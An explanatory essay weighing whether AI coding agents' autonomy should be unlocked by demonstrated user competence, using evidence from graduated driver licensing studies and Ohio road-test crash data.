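# Should access to autonomous AI capabilities be staged by demonstrated user competence?

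## What it means to stage AI access by user competence

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands on the computer that holds them. Users must decide early on whether to approve each command before it runs or let the agent work alone and review the result later. Someone who installed the agent an hour ago has the same choice as an engineer who has kept production databases running for fifteen years.

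Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can give it more autonomy with a keystroke. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists the conditions for "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions instead of the user approving each one. The conditions concern the subscription plan (all plans qualify), the organisation's settings, the AI model and the cloud provider, but not the user's skill. Since August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Another mode removes the second model's checks too. Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated container or virtual machine, but users can turn it on with a flag at start-up. *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar flag for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The flag, `--yolo` for short, removes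 both the approval prompts and the sandbox, which limits what the agent can touch. OpenAI marks it "not recommended".

Staging access by competence would let users unlock an AI agent's autonomy in steps, instead of through the usual single switch. A newcomer would start with an agent that asks before it acts, and could let it run unattended after showing some skill. Drivers and surgeons already gain independence in roughly this way, so those fields offer evidence on whether such steps reduce harm and whom they shut out.

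### Agent, autonomy and permission

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. They define its autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to act without the user's involvement, which is separate from how capable it is. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised is highly autonomous, even though it can do very little. A much more capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, repeats this distinction and the scale described below.

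Permission is what an agent may do for a given user and which actions need that user's approval first. Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil compare permission to authority inside a company, where an employee may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature (*Separating Capability from Permission*, 2026).

Feng and colleagues classify an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to the user. To show that this role is a design choice, they describe five versions of an agent that use the same model, tools and computer but differ in the user's role. Each version gets the same request, to find out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

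| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises a report on request, completes lines of code | Plans the work, chooses the sources, runs the analysis |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports | Edits the plan, keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis, can take over the agent's share at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and carries out the study, and asks which literature deserves a closer look | Comments, pauses the work, requests changes, but cannot take the controls |
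| Approver | Finds sources, picks datasets and analyses them, and stops only at a blocker or a consequential step | Supplies a password or access key, confirms the format of the final report |
| Observer | Delivers the finished report, with code and charts | Reads the activity log and holds an emergency off-switch |

Full auto-approve, the setting under which an agent acts without asking the user about each action, moves the user most of the way from approver to observer. Each role requires different skills. An operator has to know some economics. An approver has to spot the one harmful command in a long run of harmless ones, and Feng and colleagues worry that approval will decay into "meaningless rubber stamping". An observer needs skill mostly in the minutes before the run, to pick a task whose failure would do little harm, withhold credentials the agent doesn't need, and keep a backup.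 A test of one of these skills may be a poor measure of the others.

Feng and colleagues think the operator's role suits high-stakes work that calls for expertise, so a very skilled user may have the best reasons to leave autonomous capabilities off. The five roles are therefore not stages that users should move through as they improve.

### Competence and trust

A gate can check whether a person can use something safely or whether they mean well. *The AI Driver's Licence*, a policy proposal on the forum LessWrong, compares existing licences and includes a clear example of each. The British driving licence is a competence gate. Applicants study theory, practise on the road, and pass a written and a practical exam, but nobody checks their character. The process takes three to six months and costs about $2,000 with lessons. The Swiss firearm licence is a trust gate. The police check for a criminal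 record, signs of threat and a legitimate need, and the law requires no safety training.

A competent fraudster passes the first gate, and a well-meaning person who has never held a gun passes the second. The proposal mainly aims to reduce misuse, including deliberate misuse, but the licence it recommends requires only proof of identity and an online course and test that take five to twelve hours in all, with no background check. The course might prevent accidents, but someone who wants to use an AI system for harm can also study for the exam. The proposal's best answer to this is that a registry of licence holders would help investigators afterwards.

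### The user, the organisation, the agent and the action

Staging access by user competence means giving two people with the same agent and the same task different permissions because one has shown more skill. This is rarer than the phrase "user-level permissions" suggests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems that let agent permissions vary from user to user, and in those systems the permissions depend on what each user wants. For example, one traveller is happy for an agent to send passport details to a specialist booking service, while another never wants them sent anywhere. The survey's taxonomy covers how users state their rules and how software enforces them, but it has no category for skill.

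Organisations can instead set the level of access for their users. Administrators on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can remove auto mode for everyone they manage, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes company-wide rules that keep Codex inside its sandbox and block unwanted network destinations. Zheng and colleagues argue that no agent should have more autonomy than the firm will accept accountability for.

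A third option is to give an agent more autonomy as it demonstrates competence. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent starts by only observing. It moves up one skill at a time, and each promotion after the first step requires evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded human authorisation. The system withdraws autonomy automatically when quality drops. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, argue that exams like the familiar driving test may build more trust in such machines than technical checklists do. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy.

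Finally, permission can depend on the action itself, regardless of who requests it. Zheng and colleagues treat a coding agent's commit to a version-controlled project as reversible and a command to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. Codex always asks before using a connected tool labeled "destructive". No Claude Code mode runs a command to delete the user's whole home folder without review.

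Anthropic has tested how well people perform this last kind of check. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it only about 5 percent of the time. Auto mode's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The gap between the testers and the automated check may be smaller in ordinary work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic has a product to promote. Anthropic also doesn't break down the results by experience, which a competence gate would need. If experts catch far more dangerous commands than novices do, a user's skill should affect how much the software lets that user approve,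 but if experts miss nearly as many, the check on the action matters more than the user's skill.

### Four ways a gate could reduce harm

Suppose a gate goes up and accidents fall. There are at least four possible reasons, and they leave different traces in the data.

Screening keeps out the people who would have done the most damage, so it can reduce accidents even if nobody learns anything. If screening caused the reduction, test scores should predict later accidents (researchers call this predictive validity), and accidents per hour of use should drop as soon as the test requirement takes effect.

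A gate may also build skill by making people practise under supervision first. *Learning to Drive Safely*, a review of the learner period, describes the reasoning behind graduated driver licensing: novices should drive only in less dangerous conditions while their skill and judgement develop. If this works, their accident rate per mile should stay lower after the final restriction is lifted. The review concludes that existing programmes, including graduated licensing, have not solved the problem of the novice driver.

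Exposure reduction means that people have fewer accidents because they do less of the risky thing or do it only in safer conditions. If a licensing gate only cuts the amount of driving, total harm falls but harm per mile doesn't, and total harm rises again once the limits end. This mechanism gives weaker support for testing, since a curfew would have the same effect as an exam. Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010), in *Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure*, examined whether graduated licensing makes teenagers better drivers or just puts fewer of them on the road. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* cites earlier research that associates the safety gains with reduced exposure.

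Delay alone only postpones accidents, unless people mature while they wait. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* notes that strong graduated licensing is associated with lower fatal-crash involvement at 16 but, in some studies, higher involvement at 18. Some experts suspect that teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the rules. With AI agents, a user who waits six months also gets a newer model, perhaps with better automatic checks, and may have fewer accidents without having learned anything. An evaluator who simply compared accidents before and after staging was introduced could mistakenly credit the staging for the improvement.

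Researchers cannot tell these mechanisms apart from accident counts alone. They also need a measure of use, such as miles driven or hours of unattended agent work, and some record of what happens after the restrictions end.

### Benefits, costs and the two cases

Even a gate that reduces accidents may not be worth having. Its net benefit is

N = H − V − D − T

where H is the harm averted among the people it restricts, V is the value they lose by being restricted, D is the harm that moves elsewhere, and T is the cost of testing. A study that measures accidents across a whole population has already taken D out of H, and subtracting it again would count it twice.

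In an invented example, 2,000 newcomers take a test that takes $5 worth of each person's time, so T is $10,000. The test holds back 1,000 of them for a month, including 20 who would each have caused $5,000 of damage, so H is $100,000. A month of unattended agent use is worth $80 to each newcomer, so V is $80,000. Five of the 20 go to a product without a gate and do the same damage there, so D is $25,000. The gate therefore produces a net loss of $15,000. A more accurate test that held back only 500 people, including the same 20, would halve V and produce a net gain of $25,000.

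Real figures for these terms are hard to find. For V, Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes), though the people who adopted the mode may already have been busier. Displacement can occur within one product. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. Displacement can also lower or raise risk. A teenager who isn't allowed to drive could take the bus, which is safer, or cycle, which is riskier. *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents* examines such switches.

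The first argument for staging by competence is that mistakes can harm people other than the user. An agent with the right credentials can wipe a company's database or publish its customers' data, and most of the people harmed had no say in whether it ran unattended. Newcomers are also badly placed to judge which tasks are safe to hand over, which is a reason not to leave the choice to them. Many societies accept training requirements for physicians and drivers on similar grounds, and *The AI Driver's Licence* cites a 2019 survey in which 84 percent of Americans supported a safety course for first-time gun buyers. Supporters can add that staging is milder than a ban, because users can learn the skill through supervised use and the restriction ends once they demonstrate it.

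The first objection to staging access is that it requires a definition of competence, and *The AI Driver's Licence* leaves its syllabus for later work. Simple measures such as hours of use or an online quiz are easy to game. Staging would also hold back many people who cannot program and who therefore gain the most from an agent that can. Newcomers already show some restraint, fully auto-approving only about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. If automatic checks can stop a dangerous command whoever the user is, grading users may add expense but little protection. Licensing also has a history of shielding incumbents from competition. *The AI Driver's Licence* itself gives the example of florists, and one reader who commented on it expected an AI licence to have the same effect.

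## Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes

Per mile driven, 16-year-old Americans crash between four and ten times as often as drivers aged 30 to 59, depending on the estimate. Researchers have trouble telling how much of the difference comes from youth and how much from inexperience.

### Three stages

Graduated driver licensing has three stages. A learner may drive only with a fully licensed adult in the car. An intermediate driver may drive alone, but the rules prohibit driving late at night, carrying several young passengers, or both. A full licence lifts these limits. New Zealand introduced the first full scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*, and Florida introduced the first American one in 1996. By the end of 2007, 43 states had a version.

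Drivers advance through graduated licensing mainly by waiting. An American learner typically holds a permit for six months, logs a set number of practice hours with a parent in states that require them, and passes a road test. The intermediate limits, including the night curfew, then expire after a fixed period or on a birthday, and nobody checks first whether the driver can drive safely at night. In most states, none of these extra rules apply to someone who first seeks a licence at 18.

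### Fewer crashes among 16-year-olds

The usual summary of the evidence is *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011), a review for the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that compiles health research. The review covers 34 studies, most of them from the United States and Canada. Its best-known figure is a median fall of 15.5 percent in crashes per head among 16-year-olds, based on only five studies with results ranging from 8 to 27 percent. The abstract gives this as the figure for a scheme's first year, but the body of the review gives a first-year median of 11 percent and reports 15.5 percent for later years. For crashes that injured or killed someone, the median fall in later years is 21 percent.

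These figures are adjusted for changes among older drivers. In the reviewers' worked example, crashes among 16-year-olds fell 34 percent, from 387 to 256 per 10,000 people. Crashes among drivers aged 25 and over fell 13 percent in the same period, so the reviewers credited the scheme with the remaining 21 percentage points.

The 34 studies compare whole populations before and after a law, or with and without one, rather than assigning teenagers to a scheme at random. Russell and colleagues rank such designs among the weaker ones. The schemes and methods also differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results. Still, they judged graduated licensing effective because crashes fell almost everywhere, and did so after the laws took effect.

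American states passed different laws, so researchers can also study which parts matter. Chen, Baker and Li (2006), in *Graduated Driver Licensing Programs and Fatal Crashes of 16-Year-Old Drivers*, compared quarterly data from 43 states from 1994 to 2004. Across all three-stage programs, 16-year-olds had 11 percent fewer fatal crashes. The reduction was 16 to 21 percent where the law combined a waiting period of at least three months, limits on night driving, and either a limit on passengers or at least 30 hours of supervised practice. Fatal crashes among drivers in their twenties, whom the laws didn't cover, did not change significantly, so better roads or safer cars are unlikely to explain the reduction.

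This comparison showed no added benefit from requiring supervised practice. Laws with the waiting period, night limit and passenger limit were associated with a 21 percent fall in fatal crashes, and laws that also required practice hours were associated with a 16 percent fall. The difference could be due to chance.

McCartt, Teoh and colleagues (2010), in *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, reached a similar conclusion by grading each state's law. Fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds were 30 percent lower under laws rated "good" than under those rated "poor". Later licensing ages, stronger limits on night driving and a cap of zero or one teenage passenger were all associated with lower rates. Required practice hours had no independent association with fatal crashes, and neither did a longer learner period once the analysis accounted for the delay it causes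 in getting a licence.

Chen and colleagues found no significant fall in fatal crashes in states with only minimum-age rules, but McCartt and colleagues found lower fatal crash rates the longer a state delayed the permit or the licence.

### More crashes at 18

Most of these results cover teenagers only up to age 16 or 17, when many are still subject to the rules. McCartt warned in a 2001 editorial that if the laws work by delaying licences, they may increase crashes among older teenagers.

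*National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems and Graduated Driver Licensing Program*, Masten's 2011 doctoral dissertation, took up that question. Masten published the main results the same year in the medical journal JAMA with Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall. They counted every driver aged 16 to 19 in a fatal crash in the United States from 1986 to 2007, by state and quarter, which gave 4,488 state-quarters for each year of age. They called a law "stronger" if it required a learner period of at least three months followed by limits on both night driving and passengers, and "weaker" if it required the learner period and only one of those limits.

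Their model can be written in simplified form as

log(expected fatal crashes) = log(population) + β × (law in force) + controls

and the rate ratio is e^β. A ratio of 0.74 means a rate 26 percent lower than without any of the key elements of graduated licensing. The controls include each state's long-term trend, the season, unemployment, fuel use, other traffic laws and the fatal crash rates of adults in the same state and quarter.

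| Age | Stronger laws: rate ratio (95% interval) | Weaker laws: rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.74 (0.65–0.84) | 0.84 (0.75–0.94) |
| 17 | 0.91 (0.83–1.01) | 0.98 (0.92–1.04) |
| 18 | 1.12 (1.01–1.23) | 1.10 (1.03–1.18) |
| 19 | 1.05 (0.98–1.13) | 1.00 (0.92–1.08) |
| 16–19 combined | 0.97 (0.92–1.03) | 0.99 (0.95–1.03) |

Stronger laws come with a 26 percent fall in fatal crashes at 16 but a 12 percent rise at 18. For all four ages together, the best estimate is a 3 percent fall, with an interval from an 8 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. The rise at 18 can offset much of the fall at 16 because 18-year-olds have more fatal crashes to begin with, about 46 per 100,000 people a year compared with 28 for 16-year-olds.

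In the raw figures, teenagers under stronger laws had about 30 fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year, over a third fewer than the 47 where there was no graduated licensing. Almost all of that difference disappears once the model accounts for the state, the period and what was happening to adult drivers.

In the published paper, Masten and his co-authors estimated that the laws were associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers from 1996 to 2007 and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds, as MDedge's *Graduated Driver Licensing Cuts Younger Teens' Fatal Crashes* reported. The manuscript in the dissertation adds up the estimates for all four ages, including the uncertain ones for 17 and 19. The totals are 1,780 fewer at 16 and 17 and 1,343 more at 18 and 19, a net reduction of 437 over twelve years, or about 36 a year nationwide. Displacement (D in the formula for a gate's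 net benefit) therefore offset about three quarters of the harm averted, not counting the burden of the restrictions on teenagers.

"The take-home message is that GDL programs do work," Marshall said in UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* (2011). Foss pointed out that stronger laws save many more 16-year-olds than weaker ones do, with few additional deaths among 18-year-olds. The manuscript also counts delaying a crash by two years as a benefit to the younger teenager. That is reasonable, but any rule that made people wait would have the same benefit.

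### Why 18-year-olds might crash more

If some teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the rules, the laws increase the share of beginners among 18-year-old drivers. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* found that in Ohio, drivers who got their first licence at 18 had the highest crash rates over the following year.

There is little direct evidence that teenagers delay getting a licence because of graduated licensing rules. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* reports a 2012 survey of 1,039 Americans, 54 percent of whom had a licence before 18. Among the rest, 44 percent gave not having a car as an important reason and 39 percent said they could get around without driving. Fewer than a quarter cited the special requirements for young drivers, and fewer than a quarter cited the restrictions. Those who waited were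 also disproportionately from poorer households, which is consistent with cost being a reason.

In the survey, the age at which people got a licence is better evidence than the reasons they gave. People who were waiting out the rules should have hurried to get a licence once they turned 18. But 32 percent of those who named the rules as important had a licence before 19, nearly the same as the 30 percent among those who didn't. Many teenagers were also getting licences late before the laws existed. In a 1990 national survey, only 41 percent of 16-year-olds and 70 percent of 17-year-olds had one.

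This evidence doesn't rule out that some teenagers wait until 18 to avoid graduated licensing. The share of high-school seniors with a licence fell from 85 percent in 1996 to 73 percent in later surveys, and even a small group of additional beginners could raise the crash rate at 18. Researchers can't use official licence counts to find out, because the national database is too unreliable to show when teenagers in each state began driving.

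Lost practice is the explanation that should most worry supporters of staging. Masten and his co-authors describe supervised driving as "co-driving". A learner with a parent in the next seat can learn how to handle a car and how other drivers behave, but has less chance to learn self-regulation or what it means to be fully responsible for the vehicle. Graduated licensing postpones that learning by at least six months. If this is the cause, the rise at 18 should appear among people who went through the stages as intended, not only among those who avoided them. The national data don't follow individuals, so they can't show which group accounts for the rise.

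Comparing the laws gives at best modest support to the idea that lost practice explains the rise in fatal crashes at age 18. Stronger laws restrict solo driving more than weaker ones, but the rise is only slightly larger under them (12 percent versus 10 percent). However, both kinds of law include the learner period, which may account for most of the lost solo driving.

The rise could also be chance or confounding. For stronger laws, the interval starts at 1.01, barely above no effect. Fatal crashes are a small and unusual subset of crashes, with more drinking and speeding, and the model assumes every teenager moves through the stages as early as the law allows. Masten also ran the analysis of individual rules on drivers aged 40 to 59, who should be unaffected. Three of the rule variants still appeared to change their fatal crash rate, by 4 to 7 percent. A spurious effect of that size could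 explain a good part of the rise at 18, but not all of it.

Other researchers have also found a rise, including Fell and colleagues, whom the licensing survey cites. Masten and colleagues say their estimates are broadly similar to those of an earlier multi-state study that adjusted for some differences between states. For older teenagers, Masten and colleagues' estimates are higher than those of McCartt and colleagues, partly because their methods differ. McCartt and colleagues argued that removing each state's trend in teenage crashes also removes some of the effect of laws that grew stricter over time. Masten and colleagues replied that their data include at least ten years before each state's law, so the trend mostly reflects the earlier period. This seems a fair answer, but it assumes the trend stayed roughly straight for two decades.

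### Queensland, where turning 18 is no way out

In the Australian state of Queensland, most of the rules apply to new drivers up to age 25, so teenagers can't avoid most of them by waiting until 18. In July 2007 the state doubled the learner period to twelve months and required 100 logged hours of supervised driving. It also barred drivers in their first solo year from carrying more than one non-family passenger under 21 between 11 pm and 5 am, and banned young provisional drivers from driving high-powered cars.

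Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues (2018), in *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*, linked licence and police records and found no significant shift in the age at which people got their provisional licence, which allows solo driving with restrictions. This result is equally consistent with the fixed cut-off at 18 being what makes people wait elsewhere and with hardly anyone waiting because of the rules. The analysis also leaves out people who gave up on getting a licence.

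Injury crashes involving novice drivers fell by 13.1 percent a year per licence held, and fatal and serious-injury crashes involving them fell by 5.4 percent a year. But crashes were falling for all drivers. Novices' share of all injury crashes in the state fell by 3 percent a year, while their share of fatal and serious-injury crashes did not change significantly.

The closest comparison is between provisional drivers and fully licensed drivers aged 25 to 29. Injury crashes fell by 9.3 percent a year among provisional drivers and 6.7 percent among the older drivers. Fatal and serious crashes fell by 3.6 and 2.4 percent a year, respectively. Senserrick and colleagues count the difference in the scheme's favour, but the estimates from their model offer weaker support. After July 2007, the monthly trend in fatal and serious crashes fell by about 0.49 percentage points among provisional drivers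 and 0.45 among the older drivers. Something other than the new rules probably caused most of the change among provisional drivers.

The global recession is a likely candidate, since it began at about the same time and may have left young people with fewer jobs to drive to. Alcohol-related novice crashes fell by 18.6 percent a year, faster than any other type the researchers examined, although the zero-alcohol limit for young novices hadn't changed in 2007. Senserrick and colleagues suggest that the night passenger limit also reduced drink-driving. That is possible, but the recession could also have reduced it by keeping young people at home.

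If American gains shrink mainly because new drivers wait until 18 to avoid the staged rules, Queensland should have kept more of the benefit. Injury crashes there fell clearly, but there was hardly any extra fall in serious crashes, which are closer to what Masten measured. This test is rough because Queensland already had a simpler staged system from 1999 and the study doesn't report crashes by single year of age.

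### Less driving or better drivers?

Teenagers under graduated licensing drive less. *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents* uses national travel diaries from three periods between 1995 and 2009 and estimates that the laws cut the distance driven by 21 percent for 16-year-olds and 20 percent for 17-year-olds. The uncertainty range for 17-year-olds includes no change.

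Dividing Masten's ratios for fatal crashes under stronger laws by these ratios for distance driven gives a rough estimate of the change in fatal crashes per kilometre. At 16, the result is 0.74 / 0.79 = 0.94, a fall of only about 6 percent, so reduced driving accounts for most of the drop in fatal crashes. At 17, it is 0.91 / 0.80 = 1.14, an increase. The two studies define the laws differently and have wide margins of error, so neither result is precise, but they give little sign that the 16- and 17-year-olds on the road had become much safer drivers.

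The Cochrane review supports the same conclusion. In studies that measured crashes both per head and per licensed driver, crashes consistently fell less per licensed driver, so part of the benefit came from fewer teenagers having licences. Crashes also fell most during curfew hours. Before adjustment for older drivers, the median first-year fall among 16-year-olds was 43.5 percent at night and 26 percent overall, although the two figures come from different sets of studies.

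Masten found no net benefit from any level of required hours of supervised practice, though more hours should mean fewer crashes if such practice builds lasting skill. In states that required 50 to 60 hours, the fatal crash rate was about the same for 16-year-olds as in states with no requirement, and 20 percent higher for 18-year-olds. Practice is unlikely to make people worse drivers, so some of the 20 percent is probably noise. Parents may sign for hours that never happened, or the families who practise may do so whatever the law requires. In either case, logged hours look like a poor proxy for competence.

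Teenagers also break the limits. In a California survey, 44 percent said they had driven at night despite the night restriction, and 31 percent said they had carried passengers despite the passenger rule. Among drivers aged 15 to 17 who died at night in the United States from 2006 to 2009, 19 percent were breaking the night restriction. The burden on those who complied seems small. About 91 percent of licensed teenagers in the California survey felt little inconvenience, often because a parent could come along or they could make the trip earlier.

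These studies are weak evidence for staging access by competence. States tested new drivers both before and after they introduced the stages, so the driving test can't explain the gains. The studies measure what happens when a state adds waiting periods, curfews and passenger limits to an existing test. They don't compare promoting drivers for skill with promoting them for time served, so they don't show whether a test that let skilled 16-year-olds skip the curfew would work better or worse.

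The lesson for AI agents is mostly about limiting exposure. A night curfew resembles a rule that a newcomer's agent may run unattended only in a sandbox, or only on projects with a backup. The driving evidence suggests that such a rule could reduce accidents while it lasts, whether or not the user learns anything. If lost practice explains some of the rise at 18, the rule would also have a drawback. When the limit ended, a user who had spent six months approving commands one at a time would have had little practice deciding which jobs an agent can do unattended.

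### Northern Ireland's new scheme

Northern Ireland introduced graduated licensing on 1 October 2026. New learners must wait six months before the practical test, complete a training programme and keep a logbook. After passing, they display an "R" plate for two years, and those under 24 face limits on passengers between 11 pm and 6 am. The scheme covers learners of any age (Department for Infrastructure, *Green light for Graduated Driver Licensing from October*, 2026), so nobody can avoid the learning period or the plate by waiting until 18, though someone who waited until 24 would avoid the passenger limits. The government also dropped the 45 mph speed limit for learners and new drivers, which will make it harder to isolate the effect of the new restrictions.

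The logbook brings the scheme a little closer to a competence gate than most American ones. It has 15 modules, and a supervising driver or approved instructor must sign off every mandatory one before the learner can take the test, according to *Learning to Drive in Northern Ireland Under GDL* (2026), a guide from the test-preparation site Get Driving Test Ready. The supervising driver can be a parent, who will often want the learner to pass and may be lenient.

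The stated reason for the reform is that young drivers cause far more than their share of harm. The Department for Infrastructure's *Graduated Driver Licensing to be introduced in 2026* (2026) reports that drivers aged 17 to 23 hold 8 percent of licences but account for 24 percent of fatal or serious collisions. Liz Kimmins, the infrastructure minister, said licensing should produce drivers who are "safe, and not just technically competent", and the training covers how attitude, personality and feelings affect driving. Kimmins is probably right that a driver can have the skill to pass a test and still take risks on the road, which is also a problem for any other system that grants access based on skill alone.

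Northern Ireland's scheme has no crash results yet. The first learners under the new rules can't take the practical test until 1 April 2027, and existing learners have until 31 March to pass under the old ones, so many may hurry to do so. Russell and colleagues note that licensing often surges just before a scheme begins and drops just after, which can distort early evaluations. Road deaths in Northern Ireland had also fallen before the scheme began, from 69 in 2024 to a provisional 56 in 2025, so anyone who used 2024 as the baseline would wrongly attribute that fall to the scheme.

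## Ohio's driving test: how well a skill test predicts crashes

Graduated licensing gives drivers more privileges mostly for waiting, so its record doesn't show whether a skill test can identify the people who will crash. Ohio has better evidence on this because researchers there have linked applicants' test results to their later crashes.

*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* covers 136,643 people aged 16 to 24 who took Ohio's road test for the first time in 2018. In the first part of the test, applicants steer around markers to show basic control of the car. In the second, they drive while an examiner watches their turns, stops, signals, lane choice and following distance. Errors add points, and applicants who get 26 or more on either part fail. About 30 percent of applicants failed at their first attempt, but 95 percent eventually got a licence. The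 researchers matched those drivers to police crash reports, which Ohio requires for any injury or for damage of at least $1,000.

### Failed attempts and later crashes

New drivers under 25 had 142.9 crashes per 1,000 in their first year. Each failed attempt before passing the test was associated with 8 percent more crashes in that year (95% interval 5 to 12 percent) and 11 percent more in the first two months. Both increases are adjusted for age, neighbourhood income and education, time with a learner permit, and the score on the test the driver passed.

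Raising the average of 142.9 by 8 percent gives about 154 crashes per 1,000 drivers. If Ohio barred 1,000 people with that level of risk from driving for a year, it would prevent at most about 154 crashes. At least 846 of those people would not have crashed, and the number is probably higher because some drivers crash more than once. Barring 1,000 new drivers at random would prevent up to 143 crashes, so choosing people who failed the test would prevent only about 11 more.

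The gate's net benefit shows the same weakness. Ignoring displacement, barring the 1,000 higher-risk drivers for a year would prevent 154 crashes. Leaving out the cost of testing, that is a net benefit only if the average crash costs more than 6.5 times what a year of driving is worth to one person. For drivers picked at random, the threshold is 7.0 times. Almost any estimates of these two amounts that justified barring people for one failed test would also justify barring every new driver.

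Test results can therefore be associated with crashes and still be a poor basis for deciding who may drive. With more than 120,000 drivers, researchers can detect a small difference in average risk between two groups. But a licensing decision is about an individual, and most people in both groups will not crash in a given year.

When a harm is rarer, barring the same number of people prevents less of it. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Effect of Drivers Education on Traffic Safety* that fewer than 100 of 133,273 new Ohio drivers had a crash causing death or serious injury in their first year. Even if a test could find people with twice the average risk, barring 1,000 of them from driving for a year would prevent one or two such crashes at most. A test for users of AI agents would have the same limit if, as seems likely, only a small share of them would ever let an agent destroy something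 important.

Ohio's road test could still be useful despite these findings. People who fail it don't have to stay off the road for a year, and many presumably practise before they try again. The crash records cover only people who eventually passed, so the extra 8 percent is the risk that remained among drivers who had failed at least once before passing. They might have crashed far more often if they had driven alone straight after failing, but Ohio could find that out only by licensing people who failed.

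The researchers also had no data on mileage. If people who fail go on to drive less than others, their risk per mile is higher than these figures suggest, and if they drive more, it is lower.

### Passing by persistence

Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, complained that too many young people who fail the driving test keep retaking it until they pass (Ingles, WVXU, 2025). Retakes weaken a test because luck plays some part in every attempt. A hypothetical applicant who has a 40 percent chance of passing each time and never improves would have an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.6⁴) of passing at least once in four attempts.

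Repeated failures predict crashes more strongly than a single failure. Boufous, Ivers and colleagues (2011), in *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test*, studied 20,822 new drivers in the Australian state of New South Wales. Those who had failed the road test at least four times were 79 percent more likely to crash than those who passed first time. The confidence interval runs from 20 to 165 percent, so the true figure could be close to 36 percent, which is what Ohio's 8 percent would give if it compounded over four failures. Drivers who had failed a separate hazard perception test at least twice had an 83 percent higher crash risk.

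A state could reasonably ask more of someone who has failed the test four times, such as further lessons. But four failures are still a weak reason to refuse a licence. A 79 percent increase over Ohio's average gives 256 crashes per 1,000 drivers, so at least 744 of the 1,000 would have none.

Queensland has used a skill test to decide when driving restrictions end, which is close to staging AI access by competence. SWOV's *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety institute, describes the rule. Candidates who pass the hazard perception test may drive without restrictions, while those who fail may not carry friends or drive in the dark for another year. Even with these restrictions, those who failed had a 25 percent higher crash risk that year than those who passed, so the test evidently identified riskier drivers. How much the extra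 year of restrictions helped is unknown, because everyone who failed was subject to them.

### Poorer neighbourhoods

The researchers ranked neighbourhoods by income and education because Ohio's records don't include applicants' incomes. In the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods, 38.5 percent of applicants failed their first test, compared with 25.4 percent in the richest tenth.

| Group | Failed first test | Got a licence | Crashes per 1,000 drivers in first year |
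|---|---|---|---|
| Age 16 | 21.6% | 99.7% | 129.7 |
| Age 17 | 30.9% | 98.5% | 158.3 |
| Age 18 | 37.5% | 91.4% | 179.9 |
| Age 19–20 | 44.2% | 85.5% | 156.2 |
| Age 21–24 | 43.5% | 84.0% | 130.5 |
| Poorest tenth of neighbourhoods | 38.5% | 88.2% | 176.1 |
| Richest tenth of neighbourhoods | 25.4% | 98.4% | 98.4 |

New drivers from the poorest neighbourhoods crashed 1.8 times as often as those from the richest, a wider gap than the one in failure rates. A defender of the test can fairly answer a charge of bias by pointing out that the group that fails more often also crashes more often. But people in that group also have less money for lessons and for the use of a car to practise in. Nearly 12 percent of applicants from the poorest tenth ended up without a licence, compared with under 2 percent from the richest, and most of those shut out would probably not have crashed in their first year.

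The researchers' model also gives a reason to doubt that poor driving skill explains the gap in crashes. Adjusted only for age, drivers from the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods had about 15 percent more crashes over the year than drivers from an average neighbourhood. The difference stayed at 15 percent when the model also included failed attempts, final test scores and time with a permit, though it should have shrunk if weaker skills of the kind the examiner scores were the cause. Busier roads, older cars or longer journeys to work might explain it, but the data can't show which.

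By these estimates, living in a poor neighbourhood predicts crashes better than failing one test does. If only prediction mattered, a state would restrict licences by address, which hardly anyone would accept. A skill test seems fairer even where it predicts less, in good part because people can improve their parking and lane choice.

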